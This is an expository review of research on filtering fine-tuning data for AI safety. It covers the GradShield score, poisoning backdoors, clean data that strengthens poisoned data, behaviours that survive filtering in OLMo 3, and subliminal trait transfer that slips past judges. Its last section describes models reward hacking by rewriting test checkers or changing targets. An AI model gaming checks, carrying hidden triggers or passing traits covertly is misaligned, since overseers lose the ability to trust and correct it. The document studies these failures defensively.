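Hu and colleagues designed GradShield for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data, whose share of harmful examples is unknown and varies between customers. It finds a threshold by trial.

Ideally, an example's score would be the safety of a model trained without it minus the safety of a model trained with it, averaged over many runs. For 1,100 examples, that would take more than a thousand fine-tuning runs. GradShield uses the one-step gradient estimate instead:

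$$\mathrm{FIHS}(z) = g\big(\nabla \ell(\theta_0; z)\big) \cdot \nabla S(\theta_0), \qquad S = \mathrm{logit}(\text{"I"}) - \mathrm{logit}(\text{"Sure"})$$

FIHS stands for finetuning implicit harmfulness score, $\theta_0$ is the original model's weights, and $g$ is the training algorithm's rescaling of the gradient. A logit is the raw number that a model computes for a token before converting these numbers into probabilities. GradShield takes both logits at the start of the model's response to a harmful request. Training on an example with a positive score lowers $S$.

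The difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. If the model's first token is "I" with probability 0.90 and "Sure" with probability 0.01, $S$ is about 4.5. If training swaps the two probabilities, $S$ falls to about −4.5. In the two Llama models that Hu and colleagues examined, "I" was always the most likely first token before fine-tuning, usually as the start of a phrase such as "I cannot". "Sure" replaced it within about 25 steps of training on data that included harmful examples. Unlike ASR, $S$ changes smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient.

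This simple measure might be easy to fool, since a harmful answer can also begin with "I". Hu and colleagues therefore rewrote every harmful response to open with "I can help with this." Training on these examples gave an attack success rate of 100 per cent without a filter and 7 per cent with GradShield. They also checked whether one harmful request is enough to compute the score, and found that scores from a single request correlated at 0.92 with the average over nine others.

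### Guessing a threshold and testing it

GradShield scores the examples only after a model trained on all of them has failed a safety test. To estimate a threshold, the algorithm fits both a single normal (Gaussian) distribution and a mixture of two to the scores. If the mixture fits much better, the algorithm assigns each example to the group it more likely belongs to and sets the threshold at the highest score in the lower-scoring group. Otherwise, it deletes every example that scores more than two standard deviations above the mean.

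Fitting a single distribution to the scores can set the threshold too high when many examples are harmful. Suppose clean examples score around 0 and harmful ones around 6, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group, and the filter removes anything more than two standard deviations above the overall mean. If a tenth of the examples are harmful, the overall mean is 0.6 and the overall standard deviation is about 2.1, so the threshold is 4.7 and the filter removes about 90 per cent of the harmful examples. If half are harmful, the threshold rises to 9.3 and nearly all of them stay. A mixture of two distributions would put the threshold between the groups in both cases.

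GradShield then retrains on the remaining examples and tests the new model for safety and task performance. If the model is still unsafe, the algorithm fits the distributions to the remaining scores and lowers the threshold. If the model is safe but performs its task badly, the algorithm raises the threshold to keep more data. Each round narrows the range of possible thresholds, as in a binary search. If no model passes both tests within a set number of rounds, the company rejects the job.

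This search relies on the assumption that stricter filtering makes a model safer. That is reasonable when a distinct group of examples causes the harm, but it failed for Reddy and colleagues' gradient score when more than 20 per cent of the data was removed. If the model had been unsafe at 20 per cent, the search could have led to removing more data when less should have been removed.

Scoring takes about as long as one pass of fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues put the extra time at 25 per cent for a job of four passes, but that leaves out the second fine-tuning. If a dataset fails the first test and passes the second, the whole process takes about as long as nine passes instead of four.

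### GradShield's results and assumptions

Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B and 1,000 harmless examples, usually chat conversations paired with summaries. Hu and colleagues added 100 harmful examples, so about 9 per cent of the data was harmful. In the table, "direct answers" are dangerous questions with harmful answers, and "toxic conversations" come from Anthropic's red-teaming data. The "identity shift" examples, modelled on Qi and colleagues' non-toxic ones, train the model to adopt an obedient persona. The figures are attack success rates (ASRs).

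| Method | Direct answers | Toxic conversations | Identity shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4% | 4% | 0% |
| No defence | 98% | 16% | 75% |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 75% | 21% | 29% |
| Llama Guard | 7% | 11% | 53% |
| SEAL | 98% | 15% | not tested |
| SafeInstr | 93% | 0% | 8% |
| BackdoorAlign | 84% | 2% | 11% |
| Safe LoRA | 99% | 18% | 62% |
| GradShield | 1% | 6% | 1% |

SafeInstr adds 100 examples of safe behaviour to the training data, BackdoorAlign adds 11 with a special prefix, and Safe LoRA adjusts the weights after fine-tuning. Only GradShield had a low attack success rate (ASR) in every test, although SafeInstr and BackdoorAlign did better on toxic conversations. The models' summaries were about as good with GradShield as with no defence. GradShield's ASR was 0 to 5 per cent on four other harmless datasets, which covered news, maths and science questions, and 0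 or 1 per cent on three other models.

The abstract's claim that ASR stayed consistently below 6 per cent holds for most of the tests, but not when much of the data was harmful. The next table gives the ASR for datasets of 1,000 examples with different shares of direct harmful answers.

| Harmful share | No defence | One round of filtering | Two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 1% | not needed |
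| 30% | 98% | 2% | not needed |
| 50% | 98% | 26% | 1% |
| 70% | 99% | 45% | 0% |
| 90% | 97% | 95% | 25% |

All of these datasets mix harmless data with examples chosen because they are harmful. Hu and colleagues did not test whether GradShield prevents the gradual damage from ordinary instruction data such as Alpaca, where harmful and harmless examples may not form separate groups.

They also assume that the safety test is accurate and that the data contains no backdoors. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Because GradShield tests the model before scoring any examples, a model with a backdoor would probably pass, and the company would release it without filtering any of the data. The model that computes the scores must also be safe. When Hu and colleagues used one that had already been trained on harmful data, filtering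 no longer protected the final model.

### The number of bad examples left

The filter in the worked count reduces the harmful share from 1 per cent to 0.05 per cent, but for some behaviours the number of remaining examples matters more than their share. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors taught by poisoned examples, which an attacker has planted. They pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents teaching them to produce gibberish after a trigger. A set of 100 documents did not work, but 250 were enough for every model, even though the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training data.

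The pattern was the same in fine-tuning, where the backdoor made models comply with harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack's success, which depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. One possible reason is that, under the update rule, each poisoned example contributes its own gradient however many clean examples there are. Clean examples weaken the backdoor only if their gradients oppose it, and most may not, because they don't contain the trigger.

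If the number of harmful examples left matters more than their share, a recall that is high enough for a small dataset may be too low for a large one. Suppose the dataset in the earlier calculation grows to a million examples, with 1 per cent still harmful. A filter with 95 per cent recall would leave 500 harmful examples instead of 5, though their share would be unchanged. To leave only 5, the filter would need a recall of 99.95 per cent.

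The number of poisoned examples does not determine the success of every attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes a different attack whose success depended on the share of examples that were poisoned, with 2,000 out of 5,000 about as effective as 4,000 out of 10,000. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and in one of their experiments further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

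### Clean data that strengthens bad data

Adding clean data can make poisoned examples more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking (scoring well on a task's check without doing the task) with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour. When the model trained on these examples alone, 6.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were misaligned, compared with 4.3 per cent before training. When four-fifths of a training set of the same size were ordinary answers under a normal prompt, the rate was 15.7 per cent.

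Another experiment used 600 examples with obsolete bird names, all sent under the same user name. A model trained on these alone adopted a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1 per cent of its answers to prompts with that user name. When the researchers added 20,000 examples with modern bird names and other user names, the rate rose to 71.9 per cent. The judge that identified the persona was lenient, but the persona remained rare in answers to prompts with other user names.

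Clarke and colleagues explain the effect by noting that the task and the trigger always appear together in the poisoned examples, so the model can associate the unwanted trait with the task and not show it elsewhere. Clean examples show the same task without the trigger, so the model learns to associate the trait with the trigger instead. Clean data from less closely related datasets had a weaker effect or none. Souly and colleagues' attacks may have needed no extra clean data because their fine-tuning data always included harmful requests that lacked the trigger and received refusals.

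Deleting poisoned examples still helps. When Clarke and colleagues kept the amount of clean data constant, the trait disappeared once too few poisoned examples remained. But developers can't show that a suspicious batch is harmless by training a model on that batch alone. Scores that use the original model to rate each example, such as FIHS, have a similar weakness because they ignore the other examples in the dataset. The evidence comes mostly from two small language models and data the researchers constructed, so it is unclear how often this happens in ordinary datasets.

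### Testing a filter

The only direct test of a filter is to retrain the model on the filtered data, because an example's effect depends on the rest of the data. Jiao and colleagues tested two methods this way, each time removing the 30 examples that the method ranked as most harmful. One was LESS, a gradient method. The other was WildGuard, the only classifier they included, which they chose for its high overall performance. In one of the benchmark's settings, removing the examples LESS picked improved safety more than removing those WildGuard picked.

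The retrained model should also be compared with one trained after removing the same number of examples at random, because deletion itself shortens training. *LoRIF* (2026), which describes the attribution method that Reddy and colleagues simplified, compares methods at equal numbers of deletions for this reason. GradShield's tests did not include this control. The omission hardly matters for a drop in ASR from 98 to 1 per cent, since deleting a tenth of the data at random would leave about 90 of the 100 harmful examples, but it matters much more for filters that lower ASR by a few points.

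Confirming small differences also requires several training runs with different random seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports harmfulness scores between 0.73 and 0.82 for a small Llama model trained on Dolly, depending only on the seed. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026), two runs of the same defence had overall scores of 72 and 81, while a rival method scored 82, so a single run could have made the two methods look nearly equal or far apart. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) also cites a finding that random sampling changes whether a model answers safely on about a quarter of prompts.

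If ASR has a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the difference in average ASR between two filters with five runs each has a standard error of $4\sqrt{2/5}$, or about 2.5 points. Reducing that error to 1 point would take 32 runs per filter. In the GradShield experiments, only the identity-shift test used five seeds. Llama Guard's ASR in that test averaged 53 per cent with a standard deviation of 25 points, so a single run would have been a poor estimate of the average.

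A safety figure also needs a measure of usefulness, because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero. Hu and colleagues measured performance on the fine-tuning task but not refusals of harmless requests. This omission matters because their score penalises examples for making "Sure" more likely. Reddy and colleagues measured both general ability and excessive refusal.

The test of the model's behaviour should be independent of the score used to filter the data. GradShield's keyword-based attack success rate (ASR) measures something close to what its score already selects for. Hu and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and GradShield's averages of 1.0 to 1.2 in the main tests support the low ASRs.

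Test questions used to choose a filtering threshold are no longer a fair test of the chosen model, which may have passed by luck. Suppose a company accepts any model with an attack success rate of 5 per cent or less on 100 questions. A model with a true rate of 8 per cent would pass about 18 per cent of the time. If the company tried three thresholds, each produced such a model, and each model was tested on fresh questions, at least one would pass about 45 per cent of the time. The final figure should therefore come from questions that weren't used to choose the threshold.

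Even new questions can fail to reveal the behaviour if they are very unlike the training data. Under an ordinary system prompt, Clarke and colleagues' reward-hacking model gave misaligned answers only 4.5 per cent of the time, about the same as before training. Tests that use system prompts, names and formats from the training data would be more likely to expose such a model.

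## Behaviours that remain after the examples showing them are removed

A filter can delete every example that shows an unwanted behaviour and still leave the behaviour in the retrained model. The model may learn it from other examples, or may have had it before fine-tuning began. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*, from June 2026, reports that filtering supervised fine-tuning data often works poorly. It follows up Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, whose results make that data look like the right place to intervene. The earlier paper compares production Gemini models with versions that had only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. Their scores on tests of refusal, reward hacking and alignment dilemmas were very similar, so the later stages of training seem to have changed little.

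The most detailed evidence comes from Rosser and Lee, supervised by Josh Engels and Neel Nanda. They expected filtering to work, and ran most of their experiments to find out why it did not.

### Seven behaviours in OLMo 3

Rosser and Lee used OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released its training data and intermediate versions. They started from the version that precedes supervised fine-tuning, which had already gone through mid-training, a stage of 100 billion tokens focused on maths, code, instruction-following and worked reasoning. To save computing power, they trained a rank-64 LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1 per cent sample of the model's real fine-tuning dataset that kept its proportions.

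They then picked seven behaviours that were more common after this training than before it:

- using bold text and other markup
- presenting both sides of a question
- bringing in ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- giving politically liberal answers
- giving answers that favour the Chinese Communist Party's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing harmful requests and suggesting something else

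For each behaviour they wrote 100 questions and a rubric, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the answers.

Rosser and Lee scored the training examples with four methods. An LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, graded each example from −5 to 5, with instructions to ignore its topic and look for habits of response that might indirectly encourage the behaviour. A probe, a simple classifier that reads hidden states, was trained to separate responses that strongly showed the behaviour from those that did not. An activation score measured whether fine-tuning had shifted the model's hidden states on an example in the same direction as on questions that elicit the behaviour. The fourth method was EK-FAC, the approximation to influence functions described earlier. For each method, they deleted the highest-scoring 10 per cent of examples, retrained from the same starting point, and compared the result with random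 removal. They repeated the experiment with 25 per cent.

Only refusal fell clearly more than it did under random removal. The probe's apparent success with ethical frameworks probably came from training that failed to turn the model into an assistant, since that retrained model also scored like the original version on all the other behaviours. For the both-sides behaviour, Rosser and Lee also had the judge delete increasing amounts of the data. The behaviour became rarer, but no more so than when they deleted the same amounts at random.

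After a filter deleted 2,500 of the 25,000 examples, the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. This is odd because only about 50 examples (0.2 per cent) contained "valid" together with a word such as "feelings" or "concern", and only about 300 (1.2 per cent) contained the word "feeling" at all. The filter deleted several times more examples than that, although it could still have missed some of these if its scores were poor.

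Bold text is even easier to identify, because asterisks mark it. Instead of deleting examples, Rosser and Lee removed only the asterisks from the data. The share of answers with bold text did not fall. This result is surprising enough to need replication.

### Training on code alone

If a few examples taught each behaviour, a training set without anything like them should not produce it. Rosser and Lee tested this by fine-tuning the same starting model on coding problems only, and separately on reasoning and science problems only. Most of the behaviours appeared anyway. The model fine-tuned only on coding problems gave more liberal answers to political questions and more often presented both sides. Bold text and validation of feelings increased less than with the full mixture, and refusal did not increase.

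Refusal therefore seems to depend on particular examples. To check, Rosser and Lee took the quarter of the full dataset that the judge or the probe had linked most strongly to refusal and added it to the coding problems. Refusal returned, at a higher level than in the model trained without the top 10 per cent. Deleting these examples lowers refusal and adding them raises it, which is the pattern that filtering relies on.

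### A mixture in which filtering works

A filter may perform poorly only because its scores are poor. To rule this out, Rosser and Lee built a dataset in which they knew which examples caused emergent misalignment. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause it, with 6,000 ordinary chat examples, which do not. Every method deleted 6,000 of the 12,000 examples. GPT-4o then judged 800 answers, and the misalignment rate is the share it judged misaligned.

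| Method | Risky-finance examples left | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 6,000 | 18.72% |
| Random removal | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activation score | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 163 | 0.00% |
| Deletion by known source | 0 | 0.00% |

The judge and the probe can find a distinct cause when there is one, so their failure on OLMo's ordinary behaviours is some evidence that those behaviours don't have one. EK-FAC's failure is much weaker evidence, because its misalignment rate here was less than 2 points below that of random removal, a difference that sampling 800 answers could produce by chance. EK-FAC also left fewer risky examples than the activation score did, but twice as much misalignment.

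The mixture was also a much easier problem. Half of its examples were bad, the bad ones all came from one source on one subject, and the other half could not produce the behaviour on its own. The filter deleted exactly as many examples as there were bad ones. Its success here does not show that the judge could have picked out 50 relevant examples from 25,000. But the coding-only runs suggest that even a perfect judge would not have prevented most of the seven behaviours, because they appeared in models that never trained on examples of them.

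### Taught or elicited

Rosser and Lee suggest two explanations. Fine-tuning may teach a behaviour a little at a time, through nearly every example in the dataset. Alternatively, the model may have acquired the behaviour in mid-training as part of an assistant persona, and almost any fine-tuning data may be enough to elicit that persona.

A simple model shows why thin spreading would defeat a filter. Suppose that example $i$ adds an amount $c_i$ to the behaviour and that these amounts add up. Deleting a set of examples $D$ then removes the share

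$$\frac{\sum_{i \in D} c_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i}$$

If 50 of 25,000 examples produce the whole effect, a good filter that deletes 2,500 examples can remove all of it, while deleting 2,500 at random removes about a tenth of it. If all 25,000 contribute equally, deleting any 2,500 removes exactly a tenth.

Elicitation works differently. Let $a$ stand for answering as an assistant at all, and $b$ for the behaviour, and suppose that the behaviour appears only in assistant-like answers. Then

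$$P(b) = P(a)\,P(b \mid a)$$

OLMo 3 gave a usable answer in the role of an assistant 14.5 per cent of the time before fine-tuning and 49 per cent after the LoRA training. If 60 per cent of such answers present both sides, before and after, the overall rate of two-sided answers would rise from 8.7 to 29.4 per cent. Fine-tuning would have raised $P(a)$, the probability of a usable assistant answer, without teaching the model anything about presenting both sides. Coding problems can raise $P(a)$ as well as any other data, so a filter that looks for two-sided answers would not remove the data that causes the increase.

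To separate the two effects, Rosser and Lee compared only the usable answers from each version. In another test, they made the original version begin its reasoning with "Okay". These adjustments brought it closer to the fine-tuned model and closed the whole gap for some behaviours, but not for bold text, the validation of feelings or refusal. Rosser and Lee also took answers from the published, fully fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut each one off just before the behaviour appeared, and had the original version continue. It produced most of the behaviours, but not refusal or the validation of feelings, so fine-tuning had apparently taught those two.

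Elicitation explains liberal answers and two-sided answers well, and it is consistent with refusal being easy to filter. It does not explain the validation of feelings, which fine-tuning seems to teach but filtering failed to reduce. Many examples with a sympathetic tone may contribute to validation without using the phrase, but nobody has tested this.

Mid-training may also have supplied some of the material that the filter was deleting, because it included Tülu 3, the dataset from which OLMo's developers adapted part of their fine-tuning data. Rosser and Lee therefore repeated two of the removal experiments, starting from a version of the model that had only been pretrained. It needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant, and then showed mostly the same behaviours. Filtering worked somewhat better on this version, especially for the validation of feelings when they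 deleted 10 per cent of the data. A developer who filters only the last stage of training may be removing examples of behaviour the model has already learned.

These training runs were small, which limits how far the results generalise. The published OLMo 3 gives usable assistant answers 98 per cent of the time, compared with 49 per cent for the LoRA version, so the experiments mostly cover the early stage of training an assistant, when elicitation should matter most. Training every weight on the full dataset might teach more behaviours that a filter could then remove. The tests also used only 100 questions, which gives a rate near 50 per cent a standard error of 5 points, so modest gains from filtering could have gone unnoticed. Google DeepMind's report of similar failures in Gemini extends the finding to a second model family, but it also draws on forthcoming work from MATS, the research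 programme in which Rosser and Lee did their study, so the two reports may overlap.

Behaviours can be easier to remove when they arise later in training and come from a distinct set of examples. One case is the harmful compliance that Goodfire traced to preference training in OLMo 2.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Experiments on subliminal learning show that a behaviour can spread through a whole dataset without appearing in any example. In Cloud and colleagues' best-known experiment (2025), a "teacher" model with a system prompt saying that it loves owls continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any output that contains anything except numbers. A "student" model, a copy of the same model without the system prompt, then trains on what is left. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, report that these students named the owl as their favourite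 animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model did. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the format filter discarded between 23 and 38 per cent of the number sequences. Each student model trained on 10,000 of the remaining sequences.

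Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, state it, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's weights towards the teacher's, whatever the data is about, provided that both started from the same weights. The reason is easiest to see with a squared-error loss. Let the shared starting weights be $\theta_0$ and the teacher's weights $\theta_0 + d$, where $d$ is small. If $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs on the training prompts, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about $Jd$. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by $\eta J^{\top} J d$, and the overlap of this change with $d$ is

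$$d^{\top}\big(\eta\, J^{\top} J\, d\big) = \eta\, \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The prompts affect $J$ and therefore the size of the step, but no choice of prompts can make the overlap negative. If $d$ includes a fondness for owls, training on number sequences can also move the student towards that fondness. The theorem does not predict how much of the trait the student will acquire. It also does not directly cover a teacher that differs from the student only in its system prompt, because their weights are then identical.

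*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for that case. The researchers found that the system prompt acts mostly by adding a roughly constant vector to the teacher's hidden states. A student can imitate the teacher's numbers by learning to add a similar vector, which also makes it name the animal when someone asks. When the researchers erased the direction of the teacher's vector from its hidden states while it generated the numbers, students acquired almost none of the preference. Adding the student's learned vector to the original model, without any training, reproduced much of the preference. Of the 16 animals, four had vectors that did not affect the original model's answers, and the preferences for those four also failed to transfer.

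Deleting sequences is a weak remedy because they all come from a teacher with the same shift in its hidden states, so whichever ones a filter removes, the rest carry the same signal. Within a sequence, the signal is less evenly spread. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that it lies in "divergent tokens", where the teacher's prediction differs from the student's. Masking those tokens in training eliminates the effect. But Egan and colleagues point out that this defence, like the other existing ones, works only if the developer already knows which trait to look for.

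### Faithful paraphrases

Lists of numbers are unusual training data, so Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences. They had the teacher, GPT-4.1 nano with a system prompt about loving a particular animal, paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, such as a description of how microscopes work. They told the teacher to paraphrase faithfully and that its own views were irrelevant. GPT-4o-mini scored each paraphrase for fidelity from 0 to 1, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or lower or contained a keyword related to the animal. The student, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

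In a second experiment, the sentences were negative about the animal that the teacher was prompted to love. For example, a teacher prompted to love dolphins had to paraphrase claims that dolphins are vicious bullies. The table compares each student with one trained on paraphrases by a teacher without the system prompt. The figures are percentage-point differences in how often the student named the animal as its favourite.

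| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences hostile to the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

For dolphins and eagles, hostile content made almost no difference to the transfer. Repetition of the animal's name can't explain the result, since students of the neutral teacher were trained on just as much text about dolphins and did not come to prefer them significantly more often. The teachers also rarely toned down the insults. A second judge checked for this, and a manual review of the paraphrases it flagged found seven softened or reversed statements about dolphins, or 0.3 per cent of those accepted, and two about eagles.

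A judge that assesses a text's content would have no reason to delete these examples, and a rule that kept only criticism of dolphins would have kept a dataset that increases a model's preference for dolphins. The gain was large for only two of the five animals, though. No human readers checked the overall fidelity of the paraphrases, so subtle differences in meaning could have contributed. Paraphrasing also requires a model to express little opinion of its own. Training on arguments against dolphins, written as the model's own view, might well override the hidden preference.

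### From favourite animals to skills and cheating

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether traits more complicated than a fondness for dolphins, which a one-line prompt can produce, also transfer. They trained a teacher model to count letters in strings of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated instructions, after removing everything to do with letters or spelling. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3 to 44.1 per cent. Accuracy reached 59.8 per cent when they restricted LoRA to the attention layers in both models. A student trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions stayed at 26.6 per cent.

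In a second experiment, the teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on this teacher's number sequences, which contained no names or French, answered in French for 23.5 per cent of prompts with women's names and none of those with men's. A third experiment used a teacher steered to cheat at a chess task by tampering with the game. Students trained on this teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the original model and at most 7.3 per cent for students of ordinary or randomly steered teachers.

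All of these students started from the same model as their teachers, and the results varied with the training set-up. The backdoor and chess figures come from students that learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which carry far more information than the sampled text. A developer who buys or downloads a dataset usually gets only the text. The letter-counting result is more relevant to filtering because that student trained on ordinary answers.

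### Same-model pairs and the dispute over LoRA

The need for a shared starting model is the main limit on subliminal learning as a practical danger. Dubiński and colleagues note that the owl preference did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Blank and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models represent a trait. A vector taken from one model generally helped that model predict its own trait-influenced numbers, but OLMo's vectors worsened its predictions of Qwen's numbers. If the effect does need a shared starting model, it could explain the behaviours that persisted in OLMo only if a closely related model had written much of the fine-tuning data.

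Transfer between different models does happen in a related setting, *Phantom Transfer*, in which the teacher answers ordinary instructions. But Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, report that later investigations found subtle traces of the preference in the text, which human readers and LLM judges could often identify. A better judge might therefore catch some of what transfers between models. With number sequences, Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer across models. Transfer within the same model still matters, because developers often have a model generate data for its own further training.

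In June 2026, Nief and colleagues argued that subliminal learning is entirely an artefact of LoRA. They found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks. With a teacher model that favoured wolves, Qwen2.5-7B named the wolf in 1 per cent of answers at rank 2, 50.4 per cent at rank 32 and 10.3 per cent at rank 512, compared with 8.9 per cent before training. The effect disappeared with full fine-tuning, as Blank and colleagues also found. At rank 32, testing the model without the default system prompt used in training cut the rate to 12.9 per cent. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile and unreliable way to transmit behaviour.

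Feng and colleagues replied in November that the inverted U came from using one learning rate for every rank, when low ranks need much larger ones. Once they tuned the rate for each rank, transfer was strongest at rank 1 and fell steadily up to rank 256. With 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that preferred cats, the student named the cat 87 per cent of the time at rank 1 and 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning. But with 500,000 different sequences, full fine-tuning also transferred the preference strongly. Repeating a set of 10,000 sequences 40 times did not have the same effect at higher ranks, so the variety of the data matters, not just the length of training.

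Their explanation is that a model with many free weights and few examples can memorise the sequences one by one. Restricting the weights, or adding examples until memorising them all becomes harder, favours a simpler solution, and adopting the teacher's preference is apparently one. Consistent with this, ordinary penalties on weight size strengthened the transfer at high ranks. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) gives some independent support. It reports that the trait became more probable in all 12 students tested at rank 256, by nearly as much as at rank 8, and that fully fine-tuned students of a teacher with a preference for cats still generated cats more often than the original model did.

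The reply shows that transfer can occur without LoRA, but full fine-tuning still transfers little or nothing with the 10,000 or so examples of a typical experiment. Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer for each rank, so their figures are closer to a worst case than to what a developer would usually see. Transfer is still a problem for filtering because LoRA and large datasets are both standard choices. Rosser and Lee's experiments also used LoRA, so if some of OLMo's behaviours are spread thinly through the data, full fine-tuning on the same 25,000 examples might weaken them.

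### Checking where the data came from

Because unwanted traits are so hard to detect in the text, Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking provenance and testing the model that generated the data. A developer would record which model wrote each example, its base model and its system prompt. If the teacher was later found to have an unwanted trait, the developer could discard everything it wrote, including examples that every judge had approved. The record would also show whether teacher and student share a base model. If they do, regenerating the data with an unrelated model should remove most of the risk.

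Testing a teacher for one named trait can miss what the student will acquire. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) compared 30 possible answers for each teacher. In 75.3 per cent of cases, training raised the probability of some other answer more than that of the teacher's favourite. For instance, students of a teacher that loved emerald could gain more of a preference for green than for emerald.

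A test can also miss a trait that a model still carries. Vo and colleagues passed an owl preference down a chain of ten models, each trained only on numbers generated by the one before. The first student mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of its answers and the tenth in 21.1 per cent. When the researchers removed the default system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their hidden states were still shifted in the owl direction on every prompt. A developer who tested one of these models without the system prompt might approve it as a teacher for other models. Provenance records therefore need to go back further than the last model in the chain.

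Where no record exists, it may be possible to identify the teacher from the student. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that compares a model with an earlier version of itself and looks for the candidate teacher whose outputs have become unusually probable. The method correctly identified DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher of several published models. It assumes a single teacher and a final stage of supervised fine-tuning, and it is unclear which model it would identify if one wrote the data and another paraphrased it. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) describes a method that needs only texts from the student and the candidates, and identifies no teacher when the evidence doesn't distinguish between the candidates. Both methods examine a finished model, so they can help a developer decide whether to use that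 model as a teacher, but they do not sort a mixed dataset example by example.

Egan and colleagues propose a check for traits that nobody has thought to test for. It needs several datasets on different tasks, all from the suspect teacher. The developer fine-tunes the same base model separately on each one and records the change in its weights, $\Delta_j$. The useful skills in these updates should vary with the task, while a hidden trait should appear in all of them to about the same degree. The method therefore looks for the most consistent direction:

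$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta}$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average update and $S$ is the matrix that measures how the updates vary around it. Suppose that three updates contain 2, 6 and 10 units of a skill and 0.9, 1.2 and 0.9 units of a trait. The averages are 6 and 1, so the skill dominates. The variances are about 10.7 and 0.02, and dividing by them gives about 0.6 for the skill and 50 for the trait.

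On seven tasks with Qwen2.5-7B, this method recovered the teachers' animal preferences without prior information about them. Amplifying the direction in the weights made the model mention the animal in answers on other subjects, so the researchers could identify the trait. Subtracting the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss in task performance. The method always returns a direction, even for a harmless teacher, so a person still has to examine how the model behaves when the direction is amplified and decide whether it shows a trait worth removing.

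## Removing bad outcomes while keeping the reasoning behind them

Filters can detect reward hacking in code, whereas a dataset that passes on a fondness for owls may contain nothing for them to detect. A program either solves the stated problem or merely passes the tests, and anyone with the full specification can check which. A filter can therefore have perfect or nearly perfect labels and delete every hacked solution. Doing so stopped reward hacking in one study, but in another the hacking increased because the remaining examples still contained the kind of reasoning that leads to hacks.

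### A filter with an exact check

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coding task based on the Countdown number game. The model gets a few numbers and a target, and must reach the target using each number exactly once. With 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, the answer is 3 × 5 + 7. One Python file states the problem and has a blank for the expression, and a second file checks the answer. The model can edit both. If it can't find the expression, it can change the target to 15 and answer 3 + 5 + 7, or rewrite the checker so that every answer passes.

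An answer gets the proxy reward if it passes the checker, even if the model has rewritten the checker. It gets the true reward only if the expression solves the original problem. Khalifa and colleagues count an answer as a hack when it gets the proxy reward but not the true reward. They can check this exactly because the task is arithmetic.

For training data, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini write about 16,000 solutions, each with a summary of its reasoning. Nobody told it to cheat, but it occasionally did when it could not find a correct expression. The researchers followed common practice and kept every solution that passed the checker. This left 15,599 examples, of which roughly 187 (about 1.2 per cent) were hacks. The filter missed them because it used the same checker that they had exploited.

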